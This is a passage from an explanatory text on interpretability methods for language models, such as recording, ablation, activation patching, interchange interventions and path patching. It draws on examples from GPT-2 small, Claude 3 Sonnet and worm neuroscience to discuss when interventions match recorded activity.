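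A recording can also indicate what a component responds to, which an ablation on one task rarely does. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) describe a direction in the running vectors of the 2024 model Claude 3 Sonnet that becomes active when a text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. They point out that this activity alone wouldn't show whether the direction responds to this bridge, to bridges in general or to famous landmarks. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, therefore checked that its strongest activity occurred only for this bridge. Only an intervention could establish that the model uses the direction. When the researchers raised its activity to ten times the usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge.

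Recording after an ablation is also useful. Wang and colleagues could infer from the 5% drop that something had replaced the name movers, but they had to examine the remaining heads to learn which ones had done so and how those heads had behaved before the ablation.

Their recordings also helped them predict a failure. If the model finds the right name by detecting which one is repeated, repeating both names should cause errors. They tried passages that introduce John and Mary, mention Mary again, for example by saying she had a good day, and then have John give someone a bottle of milk. The model now preferred "John", the wrong name, 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. In a control passage of the same length, the extra sentence mentioned John instead, and the model preferred "John" only 0.4% of the time. The heads that normally attend to the second "John" also attended to the second "Mary".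 Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of such passages without knowing about the heads, and that they don't fully understand how the model processes them.

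## Do later ablations test the activity that the prompt evoked?

Suppose an experimenter records an attention head in GPT-2 small that responds to the repeated name, then ablates the head and finds that the model no longer favors "Mary". She wants to conclude that the response helps produce the answer, but the ablation may have removed something else. Craver and colleagues added the matching condition to exclude this possibility. It requires the altered activity to be of the same kind as the recorded activity and to fall within an overlapping range.

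They motivate the condition with two ways experiments on the worm could go wrong. Suppose brushing the worm's head with a hair makes a neuron fire in oscillating bursts. The experimenter later drives the same neuron with a steady train of 80 spikes per second, and the worm turns. She might say the neuron was "activated" both times, but the word would refer to two different activities. The bursts may have no effect, and the steady train may never occur when the worm is only brushed.

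A mismatch is also possible when the activity is the same but its level differs. Brushing a worm with a hair makes its touch neuron ALM fire faster, and stimulating ALM far beyond that rate is toxic and can kill it. Both change the neuron's firing rate, but brushing can't kill it because the rates it produces aren't high enough.

Craver and colleagues admit that their condition is vague. They don't say in general when two ranges overlap enough or what makes two activities the same kind. An experimenter can be more exact with a transformer, because she can read and set every number in it.

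### What "active" means for a head

Researchers may call a head active because it attends strongly to some position or because it outputs a large vector. An experimenter who records a head's attention pattern and then ablates its output has measured one activity and intervened on another, since the output depends on the vectors that the head copies from as well as on its attention weights. To intervene on the attention pattern she recorded, she would have to change only the weights, as Vig and colleagues did for pronouns.

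The experimenter also has to ablate the head at the same position in the text where she recorded its response. A head may respond at the second "John" and also do something useful at the end of the sentence. If she ablates it at every position, she can't attribute the damage to the response she recorded.

### Zero, an average or a value from another prompt

According to Mueller and colleagues, researchers intervene on a component by replacing its value with the one it takes on an input with the opposite answer, with its average over many inputs, or with zero.

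Much can depend on this choice. In the invented example from earlier, the unit's activation rises from 10 on the baseline prompt to 12 on the task prompt. Suppose the right answer's lead equals the activation up to 5 and stays at 5 for any higher activation.

| Replacement on the task prompt | Activation | Lead of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 5 |
| Value from the baseline prompt | 10 | 5 |
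| Average of the two prompts | 11 | 5 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 |

Zeroing the unit eliminates the lead, but undoing the increase doesn't affect it. As with the overstimulated neuron, the intervention has an effect only at values that the prompts don't produce.

Requiring the ranges to overlap doesn't exclude this mismatch. If the experimenter tries every value from 0 to 11, her range overlaps with the recorded one, but the whole effect comes from values below 5. Baumgartner and Casini (2025) consider a stricter reading, on which the same values must occur in both kinds of experiment, and that reading is better for a transformer.

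Replacing an activity with zero is natural in the simplest version of the test, which treats every activity as on or off. A worm's touch neuron counts as off both when someone inhibits it and when nobody has touched the worm. An attention head has no such resting state because its attention weights sum to 1. It always copies from somewhere, and it adds nothing only if what it copies is zero or cancels out. Zero is a more reasonable replacement for a neuron whose nonlinear function returns values close to zero on most texts.

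An average usually stays closer to a component's normal activity, but it may still be a value that no prompt produces. Suppose a head adds the vector (1, 0) when it copies "Mary" and (0, 1) when it copies "John". The average is (0.5, 0.5). Both numbers lie within their usual ranges, but the head may never produce them together.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) also lists random noise among the common kinds of ablation. Zhang and Nanda's comparison of noise with swapped words tentatively suggests that noise does more to a network than remove information. Wang and colleagues got erratic results from zeroing attention heads, which is another reason to be wary of setting activations to unusual values.

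Stimulation can take a component much further outside its range, as it did with Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge direction. That experiment shows that the direction can control the answer, but not that it does so at the levels ordinary text evokes. Wu, Zhao and Chen found that forcing a neuron to be active merely made the text worse, but this damage may reveal little about the neuron's normal role, just as the death of an overstimulated touch neuron reveals little about how the worm changes direction.

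Geiger and colleagues add that one can steer a model by changing a vector that has the same value on every input. Component C in the earlier toy model also has the same value on every input, so patching it has no effect. But setting it to 5 on the task prompt raises the output, 2AC + P, from 3 to 11.

### What a patch leaves unmatched

Activation patching inserts the exact value that the other prompt produced. So if the experimenter patches the same quantity she recorded, at the same position, the component's value automatically satisfies the matching condition.

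The rest of the network stays in the state that the first prompt produced, though, and the combination may be one that no prompt produces. Suppose head G adds 6 to some total only on the task prompt, and head H adds 6 only on the baseline. The total is then 6 on both prompts, and a later neuron that activates only above 10 stays inactive. If the experimenter copies G's value from the task prompt into the baseline run, the total becomes 12 and the neuron activates. G's value occurs normally on the task prompt, but the patch affects the answer by activating a neuron that is inactive on both prompts.

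She can check for this problem by recording the values of the later components during the patched run. If those values are well outside their range on real prompts, the effect of the patch is weak evidence about what the head normally does. In this example, patching in the opposite direction would also raise suspicion, because it brings the total to 0 and the neuron stays inactive.

### Interchange interventions

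In this sort of copying, an experimenter runs a model on a base input while setting some of its components to the values they would have on one or more source inputs. Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention. They prefer this more specific name to "activation patching" because researchers have also used that term for ablations and for arbitrary changes to a model's activity.

Interchange interventions test whether an algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network, meaning a simplified but accurate description of how the network computes its answers. The researcher writes the algorithm as a causal model and specifies which network components correspond to each variable. She then replaces a variable's value with the value it takes on another input, makes the corresponding replacement in the network, and checks whether the two outputs agree.

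In one example, the input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. A simple algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then whether the two results are the same. The base input is two pentagons followed by a triangle and a square, so the answer is "false". The source input is a square and a pentagon followed by two triangles. If we run the algorithm on the base input but use the source's result for the second pair, the algorithm has two matches and answers "true". If certain neurons in a network store the result for the second pair, copying their values from the source run to the base run should change the network's answer to "true" as well.

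With three shapes and four places, there are 81 possible inputs and 6,561 ways to choose a base and a source. Geiger and colleagues set the weights of a small network by hand so that it agrees with the algorithm on every exchange. For networks that agree only partly, they measure interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of exchanges on which the outputs agree. If the source is always the same as the base, this measures only how often the network and the algorithm give the same answer, not how the network computes it.

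We could test GPT-2 small in this way. A simple algorithm for the naming task has a variable that records whether the earlier or the later name is repeated, and it answers with the other name. The base could be the sentence in which John gives the drink, and the source could be "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Anna gave a drink to". Copying the value "earlier" from the source should change the answer from "Mary" to "John". This prediction is more specific than the prediction that ablating some heads will reduce the lead of "Mary", which could happen for many reasons. Geiger and colleagues likewise say that ablations are meant to determine whether a model uses a concept, but that they don't characterize how the model uses it.

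Their method also builds in a strict form of matching. The researcher infers what each value of a set of neurons represents from the inputs that produce it, so a value that no input produces has no counterpart in the algorithm. Zeroing the neurons for the second pair might correspond to neither a match nor a mismatch, and the algorithm would then provide no prediction to compare with the network's answer.

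Matching in kind is harder when one vector contains several pieces of information, such as which name is repeated and where it first occurred, because copying the whole vector transfers all of them. Geiger and colleagues define a version of the intervention that expresses the vector in new coordinates, exchanges only some of these, and converts the result back.

### A part that passes every test

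Even exact matching doesn't guarantee that the recorded activity transmits anything. Baumgartner and Casini distinguish a causal path, on which each variable can affect the next, from an active route, along which influence can travel from beginning to end. In one of their examples, a drug lowers testosterone, and testosterone below a certain level makes hair grow. The drug can't lower it that far, so there is a path from the drug to hair growth but no active route. Matching excludes this case, because the testosterone levels the drug produces differ from those that make hair grow.

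They then construct a case that matching doesn't exclude. A system has an input P, two parts W and F, and an output Y, each of which is 0 or 1. It also has a background D with three possible states. The rules are:

- W = P.
- F = 1 if D is 1, or if D is 3 and P = 1. Otherwise F = 0.
- Y = 1 if D is 1 and both W and F are 1, or if D is 2 and F = 1, or if D is 3 and W = 1. Otherwise Y = 0.

Suppose an experimenter tests F with the three experiments that Craver and colleagues require, but happens to do each in a different background:

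1. She tries inhibition (CR1i) in state 1. With P at 1, both W and F are 1, so Y is 1. She sets F to 0, and Y becomes 0.
2. She tries excitation (CR1e) in state 2, where F and Y are normally 0. She sets F to 1, and Y becomes 1.
3. She records F (CR2\*) in state 3. Changing P from 0 to 1 changes F from 0 to 1, and Y is then 1 too.

Every experiment succeeds. The values of F also match, because F is 1 when she records it, when she stimulates it, and before she inhibits it. Yet P never affects Y through F, because the input affects F only in state 3, where the output depends on W alone, and F affects the output only in states 1 and 2, where the input does not affect F.

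The table lists every case. Its last column shows the output after the experimenter replaces F with the value F has for the other input in the same state.

| D | P | W | F | Y | Y after the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The replacement never changes the output, so activation patching within a single background would have given the right result.

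Craver and colleagues could reply by restoring the phrase "in the conditions relevant to the request for explanation", which qualified Craver's original conditions but is missing from the newer list. This would block the counterexample if the explanation concerns only one of the three states. If the explanation concerns all three, they would still have to require that the experiments take place in the same state.

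### Different texts and mixed datasets

In a transformer, the background includes whatever the two prompts share, such as the sentence template and question format. Researchers often change this background between recording and ablation. AlKhamissi et al. and Jamaa et al., for example, selected units with one set of texts and tested the ablations on another. A unit could respond to one kind of text but contribute to the behavior only on another. This is plausible because Wu, Tonin and Cevher found that GPT-2 small relies on different connections for different groups of sentence templates.

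Even if every test uses the same dataset, averages can mislead when that dataset mixes several backgrounds. In a dataset with equal numbers of prompts from the three states above, the average value of F is 1/3 when P is 0 and 2/3 when P is 1, so F appears to respond to P. Setting F to 0 when P is 1 lowers the average output from 2/3 to 1/3, and setting F to 1 when P is 0 raises it from 0 to 1/3. In all three comparisons, F appears to carry the effect of the input, although it doesn't do so on any single prompt.

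Replacing F with its value from a randomly chosen prompt has the same weakness. A prompt in state 1 might receive the value 0 from a prompt in state 2, which could lower the output from 1 to 0. The inserted value is one that F really takes, but it comes from the wrong background.

### Blocking the other route

Baumgartner and Casini recommend a standard test for an active route. The experimenter keeps the background fixed and changes P while holding W at its original value. If Y still changes, the influence must have gone through F. In their example, Y doesn't change under this test in any of the three states. If the experimenter instead holds F at 0 and changes P, Y changes in state 3, so the route through W is active there.

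This test requires the experimenter to know the routes, to intervene on one variable without disturbing others, and to keep the background stable. These conditions are hard to meet in experiments on a brain but much easier to meet in a transformer.

To apply the test to a head, she could proceed as follows:

1. Choose two prompts that line up token by token, such as the original sentence and the one in which Mark gives the drink. Use this pair for the recording and for every intervention.
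2. Run both prompts and store the head's output at one position, for example at the second "John" and at "Mark".
3. Run the baseline prompt again, inserting the head's output from the original sentence at that position, and see whether "Mary" gains a lead.
4. Run the original sentence with the head's output from the baseline, and see whether "Mary" loses her lead.

Step 3 already blocks the routes that bypass the head, because the prompt is still the baseline and anything that doesn't depend on the head keeps its baseline value. Changing the prompt and freezing every other component would be worse. Earlier heads supply much of the information that a later head responds to, so freezing them could prevent the response the experimenter wants to test.

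A researcher needs to test insertions in both directions because testing only one can miss an active route. Suppose that, in a fixed background, two parts W and F both equal P, which is 0 in the baseline run and 1 in the other run, and the output is 1 only if both parts are 1. Inserting F = 1 into the baseline run has no effect because W is still 0, but inserting F = 0 into the other run lowers the output to 0. If the output is instead 1 when either part is 1, only the insertion into the baseline run has an effect.

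If she also wants to know how the head affects the answer, she can use path patching. As Geiger and colleagues describe it, she first runs the base input with the head set to its value from the source input, while freezing the later components she wants to exclude, and records the value of a later "receiver" component. She then runs the base input again and changes only the receiver to that value.

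Freezing components can distort the head's measured effect. If the head normally acts through one of them, the measurement misses that part of its influence. If backup heads are frozen, they can't take over, so the measured effect can be larger than the loss in the intact model. Frozen components also keep their baseline values while the receiver gets a value that reflects the other prompt, and this mixture may be unlike anything in an ordinary run.

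Keeping the background fixed also limits the result to one pair of prompts, so the experimenter has to repeat the test with other pairs and templates. She should look at each result before averaging them, because a head that raises the lead of "Mary" in one template and lowers it in another could appear to have no effect in the average.
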